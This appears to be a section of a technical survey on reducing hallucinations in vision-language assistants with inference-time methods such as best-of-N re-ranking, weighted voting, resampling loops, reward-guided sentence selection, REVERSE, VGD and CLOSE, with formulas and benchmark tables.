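Here β is a constant. Tokens that training made more likely raise the score. Earlier research found that the plain sum can favor short answers, so the formula divides by T.

The table shows the share of answers that contain a hallucination. The 7B assistant is LLaVA-1.5, re-ranked with N = 32, and the 12B assistant is OmniLMM, re-ranked with N = 16.

| Test | 7B, original | 7B, trained | 7B, trained and re-ranked | 12B, original | 12B, trained | 12B, trained and re-ranked |
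|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, detailed descriptions | 54.5% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 19.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| MMHal-Bench, open questions | 63.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 36.5% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| MHumanEval, both kinds, judged by people | 67.1% | 44.5% | 39.7% | 52.7% | 35.6% | 29.5% |

For the 7B assistant, most of the improvement came from training. Re-ranking lowered hallucination rates on the two broader tests by another four or five points. The human-judged test has only 146 answers, so its drop from 44.5% to 39.7% amounts to seven answers. For the 12B assistant, re-ranking did not lower the share of descriptions with an invented object, which was already low, but on MMHal-Bench it helped about as much as training did.

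### Voting when answers are short

If the user asks what the sticker on the laptop says, several of the candidates will give the same answer. Their agreement is evidence, but best-of-N ignores it. *VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the candidates on mathematics, science and general questions about images. Its detector score multiplies the assistant's average confidence by the share of the assistant's attention that goes to the image. The accuracies are averages over three open models, three question sets and N = 8, 16 and 32.

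| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 50.8% |
| Best-of-N by detector score | 53.8% |
| Majority vote, no detector | 55.4% |
| Vote weighted by detector score | 56.4% |

Best-of-N, which returns the top-scoring answer, did worse than a majority vote that ignored the detector. The weighted vote ranks the N candidates by score and gives the candidate at rank r a weight of (N − r)/(N − 1). With five candidates, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If the correct answer is "OSLO" and it holds ranks 1 and 3, while "OHIO" holds the other three, "OSLO" wins by 1.5 to 1 despite being in the minority. If the detector instead ranks a single "OHIO" first and four "OSLO" answers below it, "OSLO" again wins by 1.5 to 1, whereas best-of-N would return "OHIO".

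The weighted vote over 16 candidates beat a plain majority vote over 32 on all three models. Usman and colleagues also checked whether choosing by their score merely favored short answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, always taking the shortest candidate gave 49.2%, while taking the top-scoring one gave 51.1%.

A stronger model may be better at picking the single best answer. *RVG-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can find the moment in a video that a question refers to, and measures the overlap between the predicted and true time spans. Gemini-3-Pro generated several predictions and chose the one it considered most reliable. Its overlap rose from 44.4 with one prediction to 47.8 with three, 49.0 with five and 50.0 with ten. The paper reports no dependable benefit for current open models, which often can't tell a correct prediction from a plausible wrong one.

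Long descriptions are almost never identical, so a system can't count votes for them without first splitting them into claims.

### The candidate-pool ceiling

No re-ranker can return a right answer that the assistant never wrote. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N is right is:

Ceiling = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each answer is correct with probability p = 0.7 and the model generates N = 4 independent answers, re-ranking can achieve at most 99% accuracy. Researchers often call this ceiling pass@k, where k is the number of candidates. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) distinguishes generation, which produces the candidates, from verification, which selects the one the user gets.

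The formula overestimates the ceiling if the assistant tends to repeat its errors. For example, an assistant that always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always gets the others wrong has a ceiling of 70% for every N. Real assistants fall between this case and the one the formula assumes, so an operator has to measure the ceiling by sampling N answers per question and counting how often at least one is right.

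In long descriptions, each candidate may contain a different error. One may describe the cat correctly but invent a mouse, while another leaves out the mouse but wrongly calls the cat black. Best-of-N has to return one of them whole, whereas selecting each sentence during generation could combine their correct parts.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that even when a good answer is in the pool, a poor evaluator may choose a wrong one. A real system therefore falls below the ceiling, which assumes a perfect detector.

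### Resampling until the detector accepts

An operator can also generate one answer at a time and stop at the first one the detector accepts. The detector's misses impose a separate limit on this method, even though the assistant can keep trying.

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, t the chance that the detector accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, which is its miss rate. Each try ends in one of three ways:

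- The answer is right and the detector accepts it, with probability pt.
- The answer is wrong and the detector accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The detector rejects the answer, and the next try starts with the same probabilities.

Rejections only postpone the result, so the accuracy of accepted answers is:

Accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.7, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06) = 0.91. Allowing more tries raises the chance that the user gets an answer from 69% with one try to 97% with three, but the answers are still 91% accurate because the formula doesn't depend on the number of tries.

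Rewriting the formula as odds shows what would help:

Accuracy / (1 − accuracy) = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The detector multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, where t is the share of right answers it accepts (0.9) and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts (0.2). Here that ratio is 4.5. If the detector accepted every right answer, accuracy would rise only to 92%. To reach 99% with t = 0.9, f would have to fall from 20% to about 2%.

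*When to Rethink* (2026) tested this kind of loop with two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL as the assistant and InternVL3 models as the judge, which either accepted an answer or triggered a new one. The loop improved final accuracy on several benchmarks, and larger judges generally helped more, as the formula predicts for a higher t/f.

The most detailed evidence on the limit comes from computer code. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs for two sets of short tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers accepted programs that passed the tasks' standard tests, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries.

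More tries can even lower the accuracy of accepted answers, because questions differ in difficulty. For Llama-3.1-8B, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of HumanEval tasks were easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each try, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. They assumed that the standard tests accepted all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. These figures give the following results.

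| Try | Tasks that reach this try | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |

Most easy tasks end on the first try, so later tries go mainly to hard tasks, where a wrong program is more likely to pass than a correct one. With a single try, 56% of tasks get a correct program, 11% get a wrong one and the rest get none. With unlimited tries, 72% get a correct program and 28% get a wrong one. In this example, it is best to stop after two tries if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one try if a wrong program does twice as much harm.

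In the experiments, the best number of tries was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Errors built up more slowly for some models, which allowed more tries when the penalty was low relative to the reward.

The formula applies to any accept-or-reject detector with constant error rates, but the numbers may not hold for images. The standard tests rejected no correct programs, whereas visual detectors raise many false alarms. If the assistant misreads "OSLO" as "OHIO" every time, the loop either returns "OHIO" or never ends.

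### When more candidates make the answer worse

An accept-or-reject filter keeps the same score threshold however many answers are tried, whereas best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so the winning score tends to rise with N. Best-of-N therefore depends on how reliable the detector is among its very highest scores. If some wrong answers get exceptionally good scores, a larger pool is more likely to contain one. This is over-optimization, which many papers call reward hacking.

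Suppose 30% of an assistant's answers are right and 69% are wrong with low scores. The other 1% are wrong but score higher than everything else, perhaps because they contain a kind of error absent from the detector's training data. Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the pool contains at least one right answer and no overrated one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

| N | Chance that the returned answer is right |
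|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 8 | 87% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the best-of-N answer changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall as in the table, or fall and then rise.

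The tests on image descriptions show no such decline so far. Human ratings of InstructBLIP were still rising at N = 64. In Usman and colleagues' experiments, most scores improved or stayed level as N went from 8 to 32, though one older score, LookBack, did slightly worse on InternVL3-8B (58.2% to 57.8%).

Clearer evidence comes from a robotics study by Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), which examined best-of-N selection with a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scored each for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to the simulator, such as random shifts of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator.

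| Tasks and simulator error | N | Safe completion | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, accurate simulator | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, average of three errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda can, wrong positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

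Across all 60 cases, re-ranking with a faulty simulator still helped a little, but it lost most of the safety gain. Khattar and colleagues picked the examples in the last two rows after seeing the results, and the soda figures come from only ten attempts each. When they repeated the human-safety tasks with more attempts, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%.

They also tested whether a filter could prevent the problem. For the position errors, they took saved decisions, removed every movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, and chose the best of the rest. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The filter can't remove these movements because the simulator predicts that they are safe. A re-ranker for image descriptions could fail in the same way, though a text detector's errors may be quite different from shifted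 objects in a simulator.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to choose N by testing. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the turning point using a sample of answers with both detector scores and true quality ratings. This requires labelled data, as does calibrating a filter's threshold.

Soft best-of-N relies less on the top score. Instead of always returning the winner, it picks candidate i at random with probability:

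P(i) = e^(λ·r_i) / Σ e^(λ·r_j)

With scores r of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and λ = 5, the three candidates are chosen with probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. A large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and with λ = 0 the detector has no effect. On the robot tasks with N = 75, the best settings raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too responsive. When positions were wrong, the gain was only about one percentage point. The best setting differed between errors, and Khattar and colleagues compared the settings on the same tasks for which they report results.

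They also tried changing the relative weights of safety and progress. This restored the lost performance on the human-safety tasks but lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% across all test cases with a weak arm.

Other remedies lower the scores of unusual answers, on the theory that detectors are least reliable on them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features for typical answers. An answer with a large prediction error is probably atypical, so they subtract a multiple of that error from its score. They tested this on text-only questions with up to 512 candidates from a 3B model.

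| Question set | Selection | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Score only | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Score minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | Score only | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Score minus penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Penalty only | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The reward model, a small network, had learned only from answers to GSM8K questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer worked best.

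*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies related penalties for text, including one based on an answer's average distance in meaning from the other candidates. For image descriptions, such a penalty would count against a candidate that alone invents a mouse, but also against one that alone notices the clock. It would not help if most of the candidates invented the mouse.

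### Checking the claims on which candidates differ

A single score for a whole description can hide the one detail that distinguishes two candidates. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks individual claims within a limited budget, choosing those most likely to change which candidate ranks first.

Suppose three candidates describe the invented photograph. All say the cat is grey. The first also says there is a mouse, the second says the table holds only a laptop and a cup, and the third doesn't mention a mouse.

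| Claim | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is grey | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| There is a mouse on the table | +1 | −1 | 0 |

An entry is +1 if the candidate asserts the claim, −1 if it denies it and 0 if it doesn't address it. Checking the cat's color would change all three scores equally, so it can't separate the candidates. Checking for the mouse lowers the first candidate's score and raises the second's.

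The full procedure works as follows:

1. The assistant writes K candidates. Their starting scores depend on how often each answer occurs, so with no budget the method returns the majority answer.
2. The system extracts claims, merges those with the same meaning and fills in the table.
3. For each available check, it estimates how much the best candidate's score would rise on average, and divides by the cost of the check.
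4. It runs the check with the highest value and updates every candidate that asserts or denies the claim.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out or no remaining check is worth its cost.

The size of an update depends on κ, an index of how well that type of check separates right from wrong candidates. At κ = 0.5 the check has no effect. For a candidate with score s between 0 and 1, the update is:

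log(s/(1 − s)) increases or decreases by log(κ/(1 − κ))

With κ = 0.62, a supporting result moves a score of 0.50 to 0.62, and a contradicting one moves it to 0.38.

In principle, sharing checks between candidates can save a lot of work. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes/no claims, which real candidates rarely do, six perfect claim checks identify the right one. Checking complete candidates one by one would take 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

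Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of medical image questions. Qwen3-VL-30B generated 16 candidate answers per question, and the larger Qwen3-VL-235B checked them. Each question had a budget of 16 units. Checking against a fixed vocabulary or other structured information used 1 unit, having a model judge a claim used 4, and having it judge a whole answer used 8.

| Question set | Questions | Majority vote | Best-of-Evidence | At least one candidate right | Errors fixed / introduced |
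|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med, mostly radiology | 2,334 | 63.3% | 63.6% | 82.1% | 38 / 32 |
| PathVQA, pathology | 9,903 | 29.3% | 29.7% | 61.5% | 208 / 165 |
| PMC-VQA, figures from papers | 10,000 | 36.4% | 37.0% | 65.1% | 240 / 182 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, expert cases | 2,000 | 33.4% | 33.8% | 64.7% | 20 / 12 |

The method gained 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points over majority vote, but only the gains on PathVQA and PMC-VQA were clearly above zero. On VQA-Med, it introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed.

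The candidate pool explains part of this. Majority vote got 1,333 of the MedXpertQA-MM questions wrong, and for 706 of them none of the 16 candidates was right. The other 627 had a right candidate, but Best-of-Evidence fixed only 20 of them, leaving 607 missed because of poor selection. That number probably overstates the effect of selection, because each question has five options and a candidate can be right by luck.

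The checks were weak. When the larger model judged single claims, κ was between 0.50 and 0.54 on all four sets, barely better than no check. Judging whole answers gave 0.61 to 0.72, although the method is based on the idea that single claims are easier to verify. The system may also have checked the wrong claims. For the open questions, it always checked five items, including the type of scan and the viewing angle, which often mean little for a pathology slide. For some of the structured checks on PathVQA, candidates that agreed with the check were less likely to be right than those that contradicted it.

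Choosing checks by their estimated value also had little measurable benefit over checking claims at random. The difference was clear only on VQA-Med, where it was 1.1 points, but the random version there couldn't use whole-answer judgements. When Zhang and colleagues gave both versions the same types of check on MedXpertQA-MM, the difference was three questions out of 2,000. They estimated κ from the same questions they used for testing, so the gains on new questions could be smaller.

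## Selecting and resampling while the answer is being written

Best-of-N scores answers only after they are complete. By then, a false third sentence may already have shaped the fourth and fifth. A detector that runs during writing can be used earlier, either to choose among several candidates for the next sentence or to make the assistant go back and rewrite something doubtful.

### How one false sentence leads to others

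The assistant bases what it writes next on what it has already written, including any mistakes, so a false sentence about a computer mouse makes another false sentence about its color or cable much more likely.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) described this effect in text-only models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then added false claims to support it, yet ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

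Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect with 4,973 questions about photographs. Assistants answered each question twice, once on its own and once after a description that was wrong about the point in question. The false description lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 71.2% to 15.0%, but lowered that of GPT-4V, a commercial model of the time, only from 60.5% to 52.0%. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary description, because an early error bears on only some of the later sentences.

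In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed invented objects from the second sentence of an assistant's descriptions of COCO photographs. The assistant then invented fewer objects in the following sentences of the same description and mentioned more real ones. Intervening at the third sentence had a similar effect.

Early errors only partly explain why later sentences are worse. *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) counted only the first hallucination in each description by three small open assistants. First hallucinations also became more common in later sentences, although no earlier hallucination could have caused them.

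Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. When they put true sentences about the photograph in the prompt and asked for further details, hallucinations appeared earlier in the answer. They think this happened because the assistant had fewer clear objects left to describe and turned sooner to doubtful ones. If so, keeping the early text accurate removes one cause of later errors, but each new sentence still needs a check.

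### Why sentence checks need fewer samples

Suppose each sentence has a 20% chance of being false, independently of the others, and a perfect detector compares five candidates. The table shows the chance that the final answer contains no errors.

| Length of answer | One answer, no detector | Best of 5 whole answers | Best of 5 candidates for each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences | 33% | 86% | 99.8% |
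| 10 sentences | 11% | 43% | 99.7% |

Sentence selection and whole-answer re-ranking generate the same amount of text, but sentence selection needs only one correct candidate at each step, while a re-ranker needs a single candidate in which every sentence is correct. For ten-sentence answers, the re-ranker would need 51 complete candidates to match sentence selection.

The advantage is smaller in practice because detectors make mistakes and candidates often share errors. When Zheng and colleagues gave assistants five different prompts for each photograph, only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects involved an object that appeared in just one of the five answers.

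Choosing one sentence at a time can also favor a sentence that scores well but leads to a poor continuation. *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes VisVM, a value model that addresses this by using CLIP similarity to estimate both a sentence's immediate value and the value of what is likely to follow.

### Choosing the next sentence

CLIP-Guided Decoding, from Deng and colleagues, was an early method of this kind. It keeps up to three partial answers, samples three next sentences for each, and keeps the best three of the resulting nine candidates. It scores each candidate almost entirely by the average similarity between the image and the candidate's sentences, with a 1% weight on the assistant's own token probabilities.

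On COCO, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 44.7% to 29.7% and its CHAIR_I from 13.1% to 8.1%. Object recall fell from 81.3% to 79.0%. CHAIR_S still fell to 32.8% when the similarity model was the CLIP model that LLaVA-1.5 uses as its vision encoder. The encoder's features therefore contain information about the image that the assistant doesn't fully use when it writes.

In multimodal reward-guided decoding (MRGD), Mañas and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a trained judge and added a second score for mentioning real objects.

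The hallucination score, r_hal, comes from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model. The researchers fine-tuned it on pairs of answers to the same request, in which people or automatic methods had preferred the answer without hallucinations. The training loss for each pair is:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + (r⁺ − 1)² + (r⁻)²

Here r⁺ is the preferred answer's score and r⁻ is the other answer's score. The first term pushes r⁺ above r⁻, and the other two pull r⁺ towards 1 and r⁻ towards 0. This puts r_hal on roughly the same scale as the recall score, so the two can be added.

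The object-recall score, r_rec, uses ready-made tools. An object detector lists the objects in the photograph, a language tool picks the nouns out of the text, and a word-similarity model matches the two lists. The score is the number of matches divided by the number of objects detected. It is only a rough estimate, since on COCO photographs the detector found 56% of the labelled objects and 63% of its detections were correct.

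For each new sentence, MRGD samples k candidates and keeps the one with the highest combined score:

s = w·r_hal + (1 − w)·r_rec

Both parts of the score cover the text so far plus the candidate.

The operator chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, without retraining anything. Suppose the answer already mentions the cat, chair, laptop and table, four of the eight objects in the invented photograph. With made-up hallucination scores, three candidates might compare as follows.

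| Next sentence | r_hal | r_rec | s at w = 1 | s at w = 0.5 | s at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The scene feels calm." | 0.90 | 4/8 | **0.90** | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| "There is also a white cup." | 0.80 | 5/8 | 0.80 | **0.71** | 0.63 |
| "A cup, a book and a computer mouse lie nearby." | 0.25 | 6/8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | **0.75** |

At w = 1, the method selects the safest sentence, even though it adds nothing about the objects. It selects the sentence with the mouse at w = 0 because r_rec counts the cup and the book but does not penalize invented objects.

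### The trade-off between precision and recall

The next table shows Mañas and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with k = 30.

| Decoding | CHAIR_I, COCO | CHAIR_S, COCO | Object recall, COCO | Answers with a hallucination, AMBER | Cover, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.05% | 48.9% | 81.3% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 4.53% | 18.2% | 76.0% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 5.34% | 22.5% | 78.6% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
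| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 7.67% | 32.6% | 81.6% | 37.7% | 63.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0 | 24.20% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

At w = 1, the share of mentioned objects that were false (CHAIR_I) fell by 70% on COCO, while recall fell by about five percentage points. Answers averaged 96 words, compared with 90 for ordinary decoding. At w = 0.25, recall matched that of ordinary decoding, and CHAIR_I was still about half as high. A deletion filter can't do this because it can only remove text.

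On AMBER, however, the w = 0.25 setting produced more answers with at least one hallucination than ordinary decoding did, even though the CHAIR score fell from 7.6% to 6.5%. The answers mentioned more objects, so they had more chances to include a false one. An operator who wants completely correct answers would choose a higher w than one who wants to reduce the share of mentioned objects that are false.

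The best weight w also depends on the images. The object detector found an average of 21.4 objects per image in COCO and 9.9 in AMBER, so mentioning one more real object raises r_rec about half as much on COCO as on AMBER. An operator would need to choose w using images like those users send.

Sentence selection also used samples more efficiently. MRGD with five candidates per sentence had a lower CHAIR_I than selection from 30 whole answers.

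The gains were smaller on assistants that already made fewer errors. For Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, w = 1 lowered CHAIR_I from 5.82% to 4.38%, a reduction of 25%, and recall fell from 71.5% to 69.5%. At w = 0.5, CHAIR_I was 4.76% and recall did not change. Llama-3.2-Vision's developers had already trained it on preferences that included visual accuracy, so it had fewer errors to correct. For SmolVLM-2, a 2.2B model, w = 1 lowered CHAIR_I from 6.06% to 4.32%. The same judge worked on all three assistants without retraining.

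Some of the gain in precision comes from vaguer wording. In one photograph, an otter examines two frisbees. With ordinary decoding, the assistant called the animal a brown bear. At w = 1, it correctly called the animal an otter but described the frisbees as "circular objects". At w = 0, it named both correctly but added a boat that was not there.

The quality of the judge matters too. Replacing the PaliGemma judge with SigLIP, a ready-made image-text similarity model, raised CHAIR_I at w = 1 from 4.53% to 7.19% and lowered recall from 76.0% to 73.7%. More training data did not necessarily help. Adding 83,000 preference pairs from RLAIF-V, more than twice as many as in the original mixture, raised CHAIR_I at w = 0.5 from 5.34% to 7.83%.

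Peng and colleagues tried a simpler version with no trained judge. The assistant samples five candidates for each sentence, and an object detector looks for every object they mention. The system keeps a candidate whose objects are all in the picture. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%.

They then used the same idea to produce training data, because sampling five versions of every sentence slows the assistant down. They trained the assistant to prefer an accurate next sentence over a hallucinated one after the same accurate text. This reduced the Object HalBench figure to 4.3%, much lower than selection during writing did. The training data came from two object detectors that had to agree, whereas the selection test used only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

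### Going back after a doubtful phrase

Sentence selection generates extra candidates even when the first one is fine. REVERSE, the system in *Generate, but Verify*, instead writes a single answer and resamples only when it detects a problem. The assistant serves as its own detector, but it needs special training.

The training adds three markers to the assistant's vocabulary. One opens a phrase that can be checked against the image, one closes a phrase that the image supports, and one closes a phrase that it doesn't. The researchers made false versions of many answers in LLaVA's original training data, for example by replacing "a red plastic cup" with "a green glass bottle". The resulting 1.3 million examples contain 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million false ones. Each false answer ends as soon as the "unsupported" marker closes the false phrase.

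Ordinary training on this data would also teach the assistant to write the false phrases. REVERSE avoids this by leaving their tokens out of the loss:

L = −Σ m_i log P(token i | image, request, earlier tokens)

Here m_i is 0 for tokens inside a false phrase and 1 for all others. The assistant therefore learns to recognize a false phrase after it appears in the text, without learning to produce it.

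When the deployed assistant closes a phrase, the system checks the probability of the "unsupported" marker. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the system starts a correction. The usual setting for LLaVA-1.5 is τ = 0.003, because the marker's probability is typically low even after a hallucination. Suppose the assistant writes "A computer mouse" after the laptop sentence and the marker's probability is 0.02. The correction then works as follows:

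1. The system deletes the text back to the last phrase marked as supported, which here is "the table".
2. It adds a hint to the user's request that "a computer mouse" may be incorrect.
3. The assistant tries again, with more randomness after each failed attempt. REVERSE does not ban the rejected words, because that could also block harmless ones such as "a".
4. After ten failed attempts, the system goes back to the last punctuation mark, in case the problem began earlier.
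5. After 50 failed attempts in total, it returns the answer with a warning that it detected a hallucination but couldn't correct it.

The system removes the markers before the user sees the answer. Unlike silent deletion or refusal, the warning lets the user know that part of the description is doubtful and still keep the rest.

The threshold greatly affects how much the assistant describes. The table shows this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE, a similar assistant with a newer language model.

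| Assistant and setting | CHAIR_S, COCO | CHAIR_I, COCO | Cover, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 50.0% | 15.4% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, τ = 0.003 | 37.0% | 10.3% | 52.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, τ = 0.0003 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 26.9% |
| LLaVA-MORE, original | 52.0% | 14.4% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-MORE, τ = 0.003 | 42.4% | 12.2% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE, τ = 0.0003 | 25.2% | 8.4% | 38.9% |

At the usual setting, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less and mentioned about as many real objects as before. With a threshold ten times lower, its CHAIR_S fell to 13.6%, but it mentioned only about half as many real objects, so much of that improvement probably comes from describing less of the image.

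On AMBER, the training alone barely changed the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with a hallucination (36.4% to 36.3%), but it raised Cover from 51.0% to 53.2%. Adding resampling reduced the share to 30.5% but also lowered Cover to 51.0%. The hint then raised Cover to 52.2%, with almost no change in hallucinations. The system began a correction on 63% of the images. The answers for the other 37% still had an average CHAIR score of 5.1%, so the detector missed some hallucinations.

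REVERSE also made LLaVA-1.5 more cautious when answering questions. On HaloQuest, accuracy on questions that could not be answered from the image rose from 10.7% to 26.9% at the usual threshold and to 58.8% at the lower one. Accuracy on visually difficult but answerable questions fell from 39.5% to 31.5% at the usual threshold and to 18.7% at the lower one. Resampling brought no real gain on yes/no questions, which have only one alternative answer to try.

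### Rolling back a single object

Two methods from 2026 go back to individual object words without retraining the assistant. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a probe trained on about 4,000 labelled object mentions. The probe measures how much attention each of the assistant's attention heads gives to the image and to the first input token. If its risk score for a word is too high, the system deletes the word, bans it and its synonyms, and lets the assistant continue.

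The method is called Verifier-Guided Decoding (VGD). Its main setting uses a threshold that keeps 90% of real objects in the calibration data. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, this setting lowered CHAIR_I by 37.0% and CHAIR_S by 30.4%, without shortening the captions. On AMBER, it kept 99.6% of the original object coverage.

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) asks the assistant about each object when it first appears, for example "Is there a bowl in this image?" The question leaves out the caption written so far, because including it made the assistant's judgement slightly worse. Asked this way, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open assistant, answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented. CLOSE combines the probability of a "yes" with a hidden-state probe that learns from unlabelled images, then refuses a chosen share q of object mentions, starting with the riskiest.

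| Assistant and setting | CHAIR_S, COCO | Object recall, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 50.0% | 80.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, q = 20% | 29.2% | 77.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, q = 40% | 6.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 57.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, q = 20% | 31.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, q = 35% | 24.4% | 66.7% |

The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B understate the effect, because CHAIR wrongly counted 127 of its 440 original hallucinations, for example by treating the color orange as a fruit. Without these, CHAIR_S fell from 46.0% to 12.4% at q = 20% and to 2.6% at q = 35%. Because q fixes how many mentions the system refuses rather than how many errors remain, an assistant that hallucinates less loses more real objects at the same q.

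Banning a word doesn't always stop the model from mentioning the object. After CLOSE banned "bowl" in one caption, LLaVA-1.5 wrote "bowel" instead. Banned objects returned in 49 development captions, which Wang and Lai reduced to 5 by adding a table of misspellings, synonyms and related words.

The check also misses objects outside its vocabulary. On 500 AMBER images, checking only the benchmark's own object list removed every hallucination of a listed object that the judging model found, but hallucinations of unlisted objects rose from 153 to 210 as Qwen3-VL-8B switched to other words. Checking a much larger vocabulary reduced total hallucinations from 312 to 9, but also removed 24% of the real objects.

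### What each method requires

All the results in this table are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER. Most of the settings shown have similar object coverage.

| Method | Retrains the assistant? | Additional model or probe | Answers with a hallucination | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | No | None | 32–36% | 49–52% |
| CLIP-Guided Decoding | No | Ready-made similarity model | 24.0% | 48.3% |
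| Peng and colleagues' sentence check | No | Ready-made object detector | 26.8% | not reported |
| MRGD, w = 1 | No | Trained judge | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| REVERSE, τ = 0.003 | Yes | None | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| VGD, main setting | No | Probe trained on labelled mentions | 19.1% | 50.8% |
| CLOSE, q = 20% | No | Probe trained without labels | 9.6% | 50.3% |

CLOSE has the lowest hallucination rate, but it checks the same list of objects that AMBER uses for scoring, which gives it an advantage. The figures for ordinary decoding also vary between studies, so small differences between methods mean little.

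MRGD and the sentence check by Peng and colleagues need only an assistant that can continue a partial answer in several ways, so they could work with a commercial model if its API allows this. VGD and CLOSE read the assistant's internal values and control which words it may write, so the operator has to run the model directly.

REVERSE needs no second model at deployment, but its training took 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors for LLaVA-1.5 and must be repeated for each new assistant. MRGD's judge took about nine minutes to fine-tune on eight faster H100 processors, and the operator can keep using it when the assistant changes.

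## Latency and computing cost

For each sentence it keeps, reward-guided decoding with k = 30 writes 30 candidates, whereas a probe only reads numbers that the assistant has already computed. Four separate costs matter when comparing such designs:

- Total computation is all the arithmetic that a request requires, on every processor involved. It largely determines the electricity bill and how many users a server can handle.
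- Time to the finished answer is how long the user waits for the complete text.
- Time to the first visible word is how long the screen stays empty.
- Memory is what the processors must hold at once, including every model in use and the working data for every unfinished answer.

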